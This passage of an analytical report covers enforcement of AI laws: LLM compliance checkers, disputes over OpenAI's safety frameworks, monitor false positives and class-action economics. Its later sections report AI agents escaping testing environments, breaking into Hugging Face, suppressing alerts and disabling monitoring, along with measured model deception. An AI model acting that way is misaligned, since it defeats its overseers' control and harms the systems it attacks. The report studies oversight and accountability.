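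The researchers compared each model's ratings with the median of the three experts. Their main measure was a version of Cohen's kappa weighted so that large disagreements count more than small ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 0.863, and came within one point of the experts' median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The weakest model, o3 mini, scored 0.624.

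Some models were too lenient. o3 mini gave a higher rating than the experts' median on 54.2% of the excerpts and a lower one on only 1.7%. In a detection tool, that bias would cause missed violations. Telling another lenient model, GPT-4o, to be "harsh" and "critical" reduced its bias but worsened its performance on the other three measures. GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards severity instead, so anyone building a tool should measure the bias of the model they use.

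The experts often disagreed with each other too. One excerpt about credit scoring, for example, received ratings of 1, 5 and 5. Overall, their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is again perfect), which Marino and colleagues call "too low for drawing strong conclusions". Two experts with opposite biases caused much of the disagreement, and leaving them out would have raised the figure to 0.786.

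The best model scored 0.863 and the experts scored 0.651, but the two scores measure different things. The model's score measures its distance from a median, which smooths out the quirks of individual raters, while the experts' score measures their distance from one another. The model's higher score therefore doesn't show that it was more reliable. Because experts disagree, even an ideal tool will often contradict some competent lawyer. An enforcer has to persuade a particular judge, and that judge might have given the credit-scoring excerpt a 5.

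The ten models date from 2025 or earlier. Current models are much more capable in general and probably read such excerpts better, but reading better can't remove a real disagreement about what the law means. The test was also easier than real detection in two ways. Each model received the right document and the right article, so there was no chance of errors in collection or retrieval. And a model wrote the excerpts after being told which flaw to include, whereas a company with something to hide would try to leave the flaw out.

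More recently, *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 public tools that companies use, chosen from 45 that the team had inspected in September 2025. One of the 12 had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Tao and colleagues ran six scenarios, including a CV-screening system and a spam filter, through eight questionnaire-based checkers and analysed the 48 resulting reports. The checkers generally covered risk classification but dealt less consistently with duties such as data governance and cybersecurity. Their advice often repeated the law without specifying who should do what. Tao and colleagues warn that relying on them may create a "false sense of compliance".

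Only two of the 12 tools use AI, and neither was among the eight that produced the reports, so the study does not measure how accurately models judge compliance. It is relevant to the earlier step of writing the questions, because a better model will not find breaches of a duty that the checker's designer left out.

Cost is still a strong reason to use models for a first pass. Marino and colleagues cite estimates that a compliance assessment under the EU AI Act can take people up to two and a half days and cost €7,500 per system. That assessment is much more thorough than a six-cent completeness score, but the difference in cost is so large that a tool can be far less accurate and still be worth running first.

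### Comparing OpenAI's promises with its system cards

The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI in February and September 2026 are good tests of document comparison because the key texts are public.

The February allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. A table in the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main safety policy, lists what such a rating requires. One entry requires safeguards against misalignment (a model working against its developer's intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment", when the company's own staff use the model. The entry has no further conditions, but the column beside it, which describes the risk, refers to models that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

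The second document to compare is the system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*. It describes a large-scale system for monitoring OpenAI staff's use of Codex, but acknowledges that the monitoring is not immediate and would not be "adequate" for a formal report on safeguards against internal deployment risks. A tool could gather the relevant facts in seconds: the High rating, the extensive internal use and the admitted shortfall in protection.

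OpenAI argued that the requirement didn't apply. In the same system card, it called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy. A spokesperson said that proxy tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure of this. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that it has no robust test for long-range autonomy.

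The text favours the Midas Project's reading, but not overwhelmingly. The safeguard entry is unconditional, and Gallagher reports that two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found it unambiguous. But another table in the framework calls for a misalignment report when a model combines long-range autonomy with a High rating, which fits OpenAI's reading. Before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, had interpreted the clause as the Midas Project later did, but with the qualifier "probably".

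The September allegation concerned a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 and designates as the framework that California law requires. It sorts risks into four categories and uses numbered tiers to describe how dangerous a model is. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI had since released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

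OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) instead gives ratings under the older Preparedness Framework. Setting these beside the new framework's categories narrows the dispute considerably:

| Category in the new framework | Tiers it defines | Closest rating in the GPT-5.6 card |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Three | High, whose definition nearly matches Tier 2 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three | High for biological and chemical risk, whose definition nearly matches Tier 2 |
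| Harmful manipulation | None yet | None |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly labelled "exploratory" | Below High for AI self-improvement, which overlaps only in part |

A crude tool that searched the card for the word "tier" would flag all four categories. A better tool would detect that OpenAI had published much the same information about cyber and biological risk under another name, and that the framework has no manipulation tiers to assign. The serious gap is loss of control, the danger that people could no longer direct or shut down a model.

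Even there, the framework's wording gives OpenAI some discretion. It commits the company to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to publishing "details of these assessments" in system cards "or in other reporting", but not explicitly to publishing the tiers themselves. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra also provides some evidence about loss of control. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that Astra improved, but not which tier it belongs in.

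OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It added that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and that the newer *Frontier Governance Framework* explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. It had taken the same position in May when it announced the newer document. This doesn't answer the central question of whether anyone at OpenAI assigned a loss-of-control tier to these models before release.

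Neither allegation appears to have led to a case under SB 53. In February the attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. The misalignment safeguards came up again in July. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, some experts questioned whether the company had properly implemented them, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). The state subpoenaed OpenAI in late September as part of its investigation of such incidents. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) also mentions broader monitoring of the industry's compliance with California laws.

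In the November lawsuit over the break-in, the California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". This allegation is close to the Midas Project's argument, but the suit relies on older laws, and the break-in did far more to prompt it than any comparison of documents.

People, not software, seem to have found the mismatches. Gallagher's account of the Midas Project's methods, which include tracking policy changes on a public dashboard, comparing documents and questioning company spokespeople, doesn't mention AI. The cases therefore show what an automated tool could find in public documents, but not how many false accusations it would produce.

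### Testing the models themselves

Some problems appear only when someone uses the product, and a model can behave differently each time, so outside testers run the same scenarios repeatedly. The security lab Irregular, for example, ran each of its hacking challenges several times on a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI, the model's average success rate was 86% on simulated network attacks and 53% on challenges that involved evading defences. Another outside tester, Apollo Research, looked for covert deception and found a low but nonzero rate.

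Repeating a test matters most when the behaviour is rare. If a model deceives its user in 1% of runs, a tester who tries it 100 times has about a 63% chance of seeing the deception at least once. To have a 95% chance, the tester needs about 300 runs. Automation makes that many runs affordable. It also lets testers repeat the tests whenever a developer updates a model, which could reveal that the model's behaviour has worsened without the developer announcing it.

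To show that a developer broke the law, however, an enforcer has to connect a model's bad test result to a specific duty or statement of the developer's. SB 53, for example, sets no maximum rate of deception, so a developer doesn't violate it merely because an outside tester catches its model deceiving people. The result would matter legally if the developer had promised not to release a model that deceived people that often, or had misled the public about the rate.

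Even with such a promise, measurement error can leave room for dispute. Suppose a developer's framework barred the release of any model that lies in more than 50% of runs, as xAI's did, and an outside tester measured 51% over 1,000 runs. The margin of error would be about plus or minus three percentage points, so the test wouldn't show that the model was over the limit. The developer could also object that the tester's scenarios were harder than its own. A missing chatbot notice is much easier to prove, because one recorded conversation can be enough.

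### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a tool checks 10,000 items, such as product pages or chatbot conversations, and 200 of them contain violations. It catches 90% of the violations, which is 180. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 lawful items, which is 490. Of the 670 items it flags, only 180 contain violations. Nearly three in four flags are false positives, even though the tool classifies about 95% of all items correctly.

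The problem comes from the base rate, the share of items that contain a violation. Lawful items are so common here that a small error rate among them produces more flags than all the real violations do. In AIReg-Bench, by contrast, 39% of the experts' ratings were 1 or 2, the two lowest compliance scores. If 40% of the 10,000 items contained violations, the same tool would produce 3,900 flags, and 3,600 would be right. A vendor could truthfully advertise the accuracy from such a test and still sell a tool whose flags are mostly wrong in ordinary use.

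A panel of three models, like the one in the *AI Transparency Atlas* pipeline, can help if the models make different mistakes:

| Tool | Items with violations | Flags | Correct flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 200 | 670 | 180 | 27% |
| Majority of three, with independent errors | 200 | 265 | 194 | 73% |
| Majority of three, with identical errors | 200 | 670 | 180 | 27% |
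| One model | 4,000 | 3,900 | 3,600 | 92% |

Real panels probably fall between the two middle rows. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and receive the same retrieved passages, so an ambiguous sentence or a missing page may well mislead all three.

The GPT-5.3-Codex system card reports tests of a monitor that OpenAI uses on its own users to look for dangerous cybersecurity requests and answers. The monitor caught 78% of the dangerous user prompts and 89% of the dangerous responses, but only 37% of its prompt flags and 24% of its response flags were correct. OpenAI chose difficult examples for the tests, so these are not the monitor's everyday rates, and it set the monitor to catch as much as possible at the expense of precision. Even so, OpenAI lists the extra review work among its remaining risks and calls it a "needle-in-a-haystack" problem that can delay the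 discovery of real attackers.

False positives also raise the cost of detection. At the six cents per model that Mamirov and colleagues paid, scanning 10,000 items would cost about $600. If a lawyer then spent an hour on each of the 670 flags at a hypothetical $200 an hour, the review would cost $134,000, or about $744 for each real violation. Nearly all the money would go to human review, and more than 70% of the review cost would be spent on items that broke no law.

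Ranking flags by the tool's confidence helps a reviewer who can't check everything, provided that the tool is more confident about real violations than about its mistakes. If the real violations cluster near the top, the reviewer can stop after 200 flags and still find most of them. But the first 200 flags will contain only about 54 real violations if the tool is equally confident about its mistakes.

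False flags matter more for some AI rules than for others. There are only a handful of large frontier developers, so a person can check every flag on every system card, and a tool whose flags are wrong three times out of four is a nuisance but still useful. When rules cover thousands of chatbots or websites, there are too many flags to check this way, so enforcers have to choose between a more precise tool that misses more violations, a much larger staff, and acting on flags that nobody has properly checked.

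### What logs, staff and auditors would add

Public documents can raise a suspicion that only internal records can settle, as the Midas Project found with Google. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google's framework commits it to evaluations when an update materially improves performance, so the jump was reasonable to flag. A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3, whose evaluations still applied, and later added that the company had done further safety evaluations. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, the Midas Project suspected that Deep Think had been running on that model all along. Google's deployment records would show which model users were getting, but outsiders can't see them.

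An auditor with access to OpenAI's files could probably resolve much of the September dispute with one request. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and when that justification might no longer hold. The document for GPT-6 Astra should show whether anyone assessed loss of control and, if so, whether they did it before the release. For GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could request the material that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group received on long-range autonomy, along with the group's decisions. These records would show whether OpenAI already held its stated interpretation of the framework's wording before it wrote the system card, though they would not settle what the wording meant.

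Logs can show that what a company has written about itself is false. If a company promises continuous monitoring in its framework, for example, the logs can show that the monitor was off for a weekend. Language models are well suited to searching such records, which are far too long for people to read, but serious incidents are rare, so the base-rate problem applies here too. Someone also has to act on what the logs contain. The California Attorney General alleges that, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had already escaped their testing environment.

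Staff know things that logs don't record, such as why a manager approved a release after a poor test result. Marino and colleagues list staff interviews, source code and technical documentation among the evidence people use in compliance assessments. Their benchmark used only documentation because that was simpler, so even a tool with a perfect score would have been tested on only part of an auditor's job.

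An auditor's access depends on what the company is required to grant, and California says even subpoenas got little from OpenAI. An auditor who sees only what the company selects has the same problem as a tool that reads a redacted framework. To find an omission, the auditor needs to choose which records to examine, compare them with information the company didn't prepare, and speak to staff without a manager present.

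Gallagher raises a more basic objection to relying on audits. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to satisfy the law. It defines levels of risk but, by her account, attaches no binding safeguards to them. She expects that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because it is so easy to comply with.

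## How plaintiff firms turn automated scans into lawsuits

Plaintiffs' law firms can't inspect a company's files before they sue, so they start from what is public. Many work for a contingency fee, meaning they pay the costs of a case themselves and keep a share of any money it brings in. Before taking a case, such a firm has to judge whether its share of the likely recovery, multiplied by the chance of recovering anything, exceeds the cost of finding and investigating the violation, recruiting clients and litigating.

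### What makes a case worth taking

A firm that keeps 35% of any recovery and thinks it has a 30% chance of getting one can expect to earn 10.5 cents per dollar of potential recovery, or $1.05 million on a $10 million case. The costs in this table are invented, and each is an average that allows for the chance of an early settlement.

| Cost | Without AI tools | With AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the violation | $100,000 | $5,000 |
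| Investigating it | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Recruiting clients | $100,000 | $45,000 |
| Drafting and routine motions | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Experts, discovery, trial and appeal | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Total | $1,150,000 | $850,000 |

The tools change the firm's expected result from a $100,000 loss, which would lead it to turn the case down, to a $200,000 profit. But they lower the smallest recovery worth pursuing only from about $11 million to about $8.1 million. Even if every cost but the last one listed were zero, the firm would still need a likely recovery of about $6.7 million.

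Picking better cases can matter as much as cutting costs. If the firm raised its chance of a recovery from 30% to 40% without cutting any costs, the smallest worthwhile recovery would be about $8.2 million, nearly the same as with all the savings in the table. This may be why companies that sell case-finding tools also sell predictions.

The costs that AI doesn't lower are likely to be especially high in cases about AI. In discovery, each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. A plaintiff who claims that a model discriminates may need the developer's test results and training records, experts to analyse them, and documents from any vendor that supplied part of the system. Developers have commercial reasons to resist these demands. If California is right that OpenAI answered the attorney general's subpoenas with little more than public material, a private firm could expect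 at least as much resistance, and would have to overcome it at its own expense.

AI can't yet do much of this work dependably. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, cite an October 2026 evaluation in which the leading model fully passed only about a quarter of complex, multi-step legal tasks. All three work for a company that makes legal AI benchmarks, though it did not make this test. They also report that revenue at the largest American law firms grew 13% in 2025 while billable hours barely changed, so these firms earned more per hour. If developers hire such firms to defend them, AI has not made the defence cheaper, which gives developers a reason to settle early and helps plaintiffs.

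### Darrow's route from a flag to a case

Darrow, an Israeli company founded in 2020, sells a service meant to reduce the early costs of a lawsuit. In May 2026 it launched a platform where law firms can find, evaluate and track cases, the legal technology site LawNext reported after company executives demonstrated it.

Detection software searches public material, such as consumer complaints, social media posts and government databases, for signs of violations, according to *How AI Could Detect the Next Class Action*, Darrow's summary of a Law.com article. Darrow told LawNext that it tests companies against 164 "legal weaknesses". For each one, it lists the signs to look for and the laws that may apply. The signs of inadequate consent to data collection include a pre-ticked consent box and a cookie banner that offers only "accept all".

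For each possible case, the platform shows the estimated class size, damages, lawyers' fees and time to settlement, along with the defendant's annual revenue as a guide to whether it could pay. Damages are easier to estimate under some laws than others. Statutory damages are roughly the amount per person times the number of people affected. Where plaintiffs must prove their losses, the estimate depends on what each of them would have had without the violation, and a public web page rarely contains enough information to work that out.

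Darrow says that lawyers who used to work at large American firms vet every case. The customer then gets a memo with the supporting evidence and a comparison with similar lawsuits. In the demonstration, the platform compared one case with 220 others, of which 27% had reached a court-approved settlement, 26% had ended in judgment for the defendant, 16% had ended in voluntary dismissal and 19% were still in progress. About a third of the cases no longer in progress had settled with a court's approval. A firm could use that figure as a first guess at its chance of a recovery, but a case that starts from a scan may do better or worse, because lawyers chose most of the earlier cases by other means, perhaps after a client came to them with strong claims.

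A class action also needs at least one named plaintiff whom the violation affected. Darrow calls the usual ways of finding such people "arduous and risky" and sells law firms a service, PlaintiffLink, that finds them. PlaintiffLink uses targeted online advertising and AI vetting, according to Sacra, an investor research site. Scanning can reveal a violation before any victim complains or even knows of it, so recruiting plaintiffs matters more for firms that scan than for a traditional practice.

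Darrow charges a subscription plus fees that rise with use. Sacra says a firm can also reserve a case for itself. This reduces, at least among Darrow's own customers, the duplicated searching that Polinsky and Shavell expected when anyone may claim the reward. Darrow also sells to insurers, investors and corporate compliance teams. It approached compliance teams first, but they doubted that anyone could predict what plaintiffs' lawyers would target, so it turned to the lawyers instead.

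### Whether such tools produce more or better lawsuits

Most of the evidence comes from the company Darrow, which told LawNext that lawyers using its tools have uncovered $22 billion in "litigation-linked risk". Darrow also said that in one year it identified $10.3 billion of exposure under the federal law on employee benefit plans before anyone had filed a complaint, and that $7.7 billion of this became active cases within the year.

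About 75% of the exposure Darrow flagged ended up in court. But Darrow sells its findings to the firms that file the lawsuits, so the high rate may show that it is good at persuading lawyers to sue rather than at recognizing violations. A filed case may still fail, and the exposure figures are estimates of what defendants might owe, not of harm done or money recovered.

In the best-known individual case, plaintiffs alleged that the dating app Bumble had collected face scans from users in Illinois without consent. Darrow had found the basis for the claim in the app's privacy policies, according to a copy of a Forbes profile on MEXC. Bumble denied the allegations but settled for $40 million. The plaintiffs' lawyers received $14 million, or 35%, and thousands of users received about $1,900 each. Katrina Carroll, who led the case, told Forbes that Darrow "enabled me to file cases that I would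 never have filed", as quoted in Darrow's *This AI-Fueled Startup Is Helping Attorneys Find New Class Action Lawsuits*.

Carroll's account is evidence that the tool led her firm to file at least some lawsuits it would not otherwise have filed. But she is a satisfied customer, and her account doesn't show whether another firm would have found the same violation a year later. A proper test would compare similar firms with and without the tool, counting how many cases each filed and how many survived a motion to dismiss. Without that comparison, it is reasonable to believe that case-finding tools increase filings, but there is little basis for saying by how much or whether the cases are any good.

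Rain Intelligence also looks for new class actions, while EvenUp and Supio mainly help firms prepare cases they already have. Those two tools lower the cost of investigation and drafting without identifying new potential defendants.

### Suing without a lawyer

AI also helps people who sue on their own. Zhang and colleagues model someone who can hire a lawyer, sue alone or do nothing. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins half the time, while people who represent themselves put $3,000 worth of effort into drafting and win 10% of the time. Nobody would sue alone, because claims below $20,000 aren't worth bringing and larger ones are worth hiring a lawyer for.

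If AI cuts the effort of drafting to the equivalent of $500, suing without a lawyer becomes the best choice for claims between $5,000 and $23,750. Without AI, people in that range with claims above $20,000 would have hired a lawyer, and the rest would have done nothing.

Self-representation in American federal courts has risen sharply. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that between 2005 and 2022 about 11% of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions, had a party without a lawyer. In the 2025 fiscal year the share was 16.8%. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, and by May the count for 2026 had reached 29,323, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). Cases with lawyers on both sides did not decline, which suggests that many of the additional plaintiffs would not have sued before.

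The increase came mostly in civil rights, consumer credit and similar cases, where writing the complaint is a large part of the work. There was almost no increase in patent and securities cases, which need experts and long discovery. This pattern matches the cost table above, in which AI lowers the cost of drafting but not of the later stages.

None of this proves that AI caused the increase. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts noted in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that consumer debt and defaults have also grown. Zhang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of AI by comparing ordinary cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 districts, presumably because prisoners have much less access to chatbots. Self-representation rose 6.6 percentage points more in the ordinary cases, or 5.7 points after adjusting for earlier trends. This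 makes AI a more likely explanation, but rising consumer debt would also affect people outside prison more than prisoners.

Direct measurement supports this but is less precise than it looks. Shah and Levy ran an AI detector on 1,600 federal complaints and found AI-written text in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that, excluding debt collection, more than a third of the 2026 civil suits examined in California's Santa Clara and San Francisco counties showed signs of AI drafting. That finding comes from a Stanford team, which warns that one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings (Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*).

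The success rate has not risen with the number of lawsuits. Plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) used features of the writing to identify complaints that AI had probably helped to draft. Among finished cases, courts dismissed 61.1% of these, against 53.6% of the others. The probable AI complaints had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, against 4.4 for the others. 79% of them came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, against 70% of the others, so habitual litigants with weak claims don't seem to explain the higher dismissal rate. Chatbots may instead make weak cases look presentable enough to file.

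Some AI-assisted court filings cite cases that don't exist. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI, usually false citations of this kind. At the start of June 2026 it contained 1,058 American cases, about 60% involving people without lawyers and 40% involving lawyers, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). By October 10 the American total had reached 1,492, out of 2,184 worldwide, according to the software vendor Vaquill. These counts include only errors that a court noticed and wrote about, and they can't give an error rate without the total number of AI-assisted filings.

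Shah and Levy found that in the second quarter of 2025, cases without lawyers generated 158% more docket entries per court in their first six months than before AI arrived. The number of judges has hardly grown, so these cases leave less time for other suits, including well-founded ones against AI developers.

People who sue without a lawyer pose only a modest direct threat to developers. American courts generally don't let them represent a class, so they can usually claim only for their own losses. Large claims still depend on law firms and on whether a judge will let thousands of people sue together.

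### When claims about AI can be joined

A firm that finds a violation worth $300 to each of 100,000 people has a $30 million case if a court certifies the class, meaning that it allows the group to sue as one. Without certification, each person would have to sue separately over $300, which nobody will do. To be certified, a class must raise questions that have the same answer for everyone in it, and in most suits for money those shared questions must outweigh the individual ones.

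AI can make class actions easier to bring by replacing many human decisions with one system. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a nationwide class of women who alleged discrimination in pay and promotion, largely because thousands of managers had made the decisions at their own discretion. If Wal-Mart had scored every candidate with the same algorithm, the women could have asked the single question of whether that algorithm was biased. Lawsuits over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, build on the same idea. The plaintiffs argue that landlords who once set their own rents handed the decision to a shared system. The defendants reply that each landlord was free to reject RealPage's recommendations.

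AI can also make plaintiffs' claims less alike. A bank that used to send every customer the same leaflet may now offer a chatbot that talks with each customer differently. Developers also build some randomness into these systems, so two customers with the same income and question may get different advice. A misleading leaflet would have misled every customer in the same way, but a court may need to read each conversation to decide whether the chatbot misled that customer.

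Legislators can affect how much plaintiffs' claims have in common by choosing whom to hold liable. A developer designs and trains a system once, while its customers use it in thousands of different ways, so claims about the developer's conduct are more alike. In copyright, for example, if training a model on protected books is unlawful, each author needs to show that their book was in the training data, which a search of the developer's records may settle. But if the violation is an output that copies a book, a court may have to compare individual texts and consider what the user asked for.

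Weaker causation requirements also help plaintiff firms. In *Baker v. CVS*, a job applicant argued that an AI-scored video interview amounted to a lie detector test, which Massachusetts employers may not require. Under that theory, the test itself was the violation, so every applicant who took it had the same claim, regardless of score. Claims under Illinois's biometric privacy law, like the one against Bumble, work similarly. But a company may owe large sums to people it didn't hurt, and federal courts may refuse to hear plaintiffs who can't identify a concrete injury.

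For example, a developer might sell 200 employers an AI interviewer that records applicants on video, scores them and answers their questions about the job.

- If it stores face scans without the consent that the law requires, it treats all applicants alike, and a class is fairly easy to certify.
- If it gives some applicants false information about pay, the claims depend on what it told each person and whether they relied on it. A class is unlikely.
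- If it scores women lower than equally qualified men, the bias may be easy to prove for women as a group and impossible to prove for any one of them.

Discrimination is the hardest of these to handle. If the tool rejected 12,000 women and an unbiased version would have rejected 9,000, bias caused 3,000 additional rejections. Nobody can tell which 3,000 women were affected, because two equally fair models would still disagree about individual applicants. If a wrongful rejection costs $2,000 on average, the total harm is $6 million. A law that required each woman to prove that bias caused her own rejection would leave almost all of them without compensation.

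A law could instead presume that bias caused every rejection. The developer would then owe $24 million, four times the harm. Or a court could set damages at $6 million and pay each of the 12,000 women $500. The total would match the harm, but the actual victims would receive only a quarter of their loss. Judges have been reluctant to award damages this way in similar toxic chemical cases, where statistics can show that a product caused a fifth of the cancers in a town but not which people's cancers it caused.

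The choice also determines whether anyone sues. Even with AI tools, the firm in the earlier example needed a likely recovery of about $8.1 million. It would take the $24 million case but turn down the $6 million one, in which the developer pays for exactly the harm it did. Making the developer liable, and not just the 200 employers, matters for the same reason. The average employer rejected only 60 of these women, so a separate suit against each employer would be far too small for the firm to take.

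Plaintiffs may not be able to sue in court, because many companies' terms require customers to take disputes to private arbitration one at a time, and American courts generally enforce such terms. A plaintiff firm can respond by filing thousands of arbitration claims at once, and Sacra says PlaintiffLink also recruits people for these claims.

### Where private firms have little reason to look

Darrow's summary of the Law.com article lists privacy breaches, price fixing, labour violations, misleading product labels and securities fraud as the violations that case-finding tools most often turn up. These have typically affected many people who have already lost something or are entitled to a sum set by statute. LawNext asked Darrow's chief executive, Evya Ben Artzi, whether ranking cases by value would lead firms to ignore smaller claims. He replied that individual violations are becoming rarer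 as companies apply their policies more systematically, and that the systematic ones remain. He may be right, but a one-off violation would still rank near the bottom when cases are sorted by value.

A severe risk that hasn't yet caused any loss wouldn't appear on the list. If a developer released a model without a promised safeguard and so created a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster, the expected harm would be $100 million, more than twice the Bumble settlement. But until the disaster happened, there would be no victims to recruit and no damages to estimate. The likely recovery would be zero, so a contingency firm would have no reason to sue, even if a free scan found the missing safeguard and the law allowed the suit.

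A firm might challenge the same conduct indirectly, by arguing that customers paid for a product the developer had described as safer than it was. Damages would then be some part of their subscription fees, depending on how many people had subscribed and what they paid. They would be the same whether the missing safeguard created a 1% or a 10% chance of disaster.

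## Who has the right to act on a violation

A law firm can bring a case, however profitable, only if the law gives it the right to do so. The state laws on frontier models leave enforcement to attorneys general. Some narrower AI laws let injured people sue, and the European Union relies mainly on regulators.

| Law | Who may enforce it | What a breach can cost | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
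| California SB 53 (frontier models) | The attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act (frontier models) | The attorney general | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (frontier models) | The attorney general | Civil penalties | Begins to apply January 1, 2027 |
| California SB 243 (companion chatbots) | People whom a violation has injured | $1,000 per violation or the actual loss, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees and a court order | In force |
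| EU AI Act | The European Commission for general-purpose models, national authorities for most other systems | For most breaches, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; for banned practices, €35 million or 7% | Applies in stages; the Commission has had the power to fine model makers since August 2, 2026 |

For a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover, 3% is $600 million, 600 times the most California can claim for one violation of SB 53.

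California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. A scan can easily find a missing notice, but only people who have suffered an actual injury may sue, and most users who never saw a notice probably haven't suffered one.

Under SB 53, an outsider who finds a violation can only pass it on as a tip. The act, as reproduced by AGORA, requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents. The office must review developers' reports but only "may review" those from the public, and it has no power to seek the penalty. The channel doesn't cover other violations, such as a system card that contradicts the developer's framework. Anyone can send such a finding to the attorney general, but the act gives the sender no right to a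 reply, a decision or an appeal.

The attorney general's office has to weigh each tip against other uses of its staff. Its complaint against OpenAI lists eight of its lawyers besides Attorney General Bonta. An SB 53 case that occupied four lawyers could bring in at most $1 million per violation, and it would have to compete with cases that could bring in much more. A low cap therefore weakens the office's incentive to sue as well as the developer's incentive to comply.

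Legislators chose this arrangement. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that they dropped liability provisions from SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied against them. SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, also relied on the attorney general, but its penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

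### Proposals to override state law

Congress could take these powers away from the states, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In July Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, and their draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate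 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

These are still proposals. States were passing more AI rules six months after President Trump had warned them not to, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The administration has kept pressuring states, and in July it singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, although Colorado had already repealed the law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

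The effect of any override will depend heavily on its wording. A ban on state laws that target AI development would probably suspend SB 53, but it might not affect consumer-protection laws that apply to every business. Attorneys general could then still sue AI developers under those laws, but breaking a published framework would no longer be grounds for a suit by itself.

### California's suit against OpenAI

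The California Attorney General's suit over the Hugging Face break-in shows why a state might prefer those general laws even while SB 53 is in force. The suit alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from its models during experiments while assuring the public that it ran those experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that similar attacks reached foreign government databases of sensitive health information, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself.

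About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators. Boone adds that the suit cites OpenAI's early October report that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

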